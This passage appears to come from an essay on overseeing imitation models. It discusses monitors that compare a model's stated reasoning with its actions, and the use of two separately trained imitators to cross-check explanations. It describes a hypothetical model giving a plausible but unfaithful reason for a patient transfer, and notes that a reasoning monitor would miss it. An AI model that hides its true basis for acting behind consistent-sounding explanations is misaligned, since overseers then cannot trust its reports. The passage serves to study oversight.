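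With two imitators, the overseer can compare their outputs without relying on the action clone to explain itself. A single system allows a similar check. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that compare a driving model's written reasoning with its planned path, using 150 examples from simulated drives. Such a monitor can catch a car whose reasoning calls for a stop but whose planned path continues. It would not catch the nurse's imitator citing a fever when it transferred patient A because he had gone quiet, since the stated reason is consistent with the transfer. Two separately trained imitators would also agree about patient A, but they would differ about patient C, and the nurse's answer about that case could lead the doctors to re-examine the explanation for patient A.
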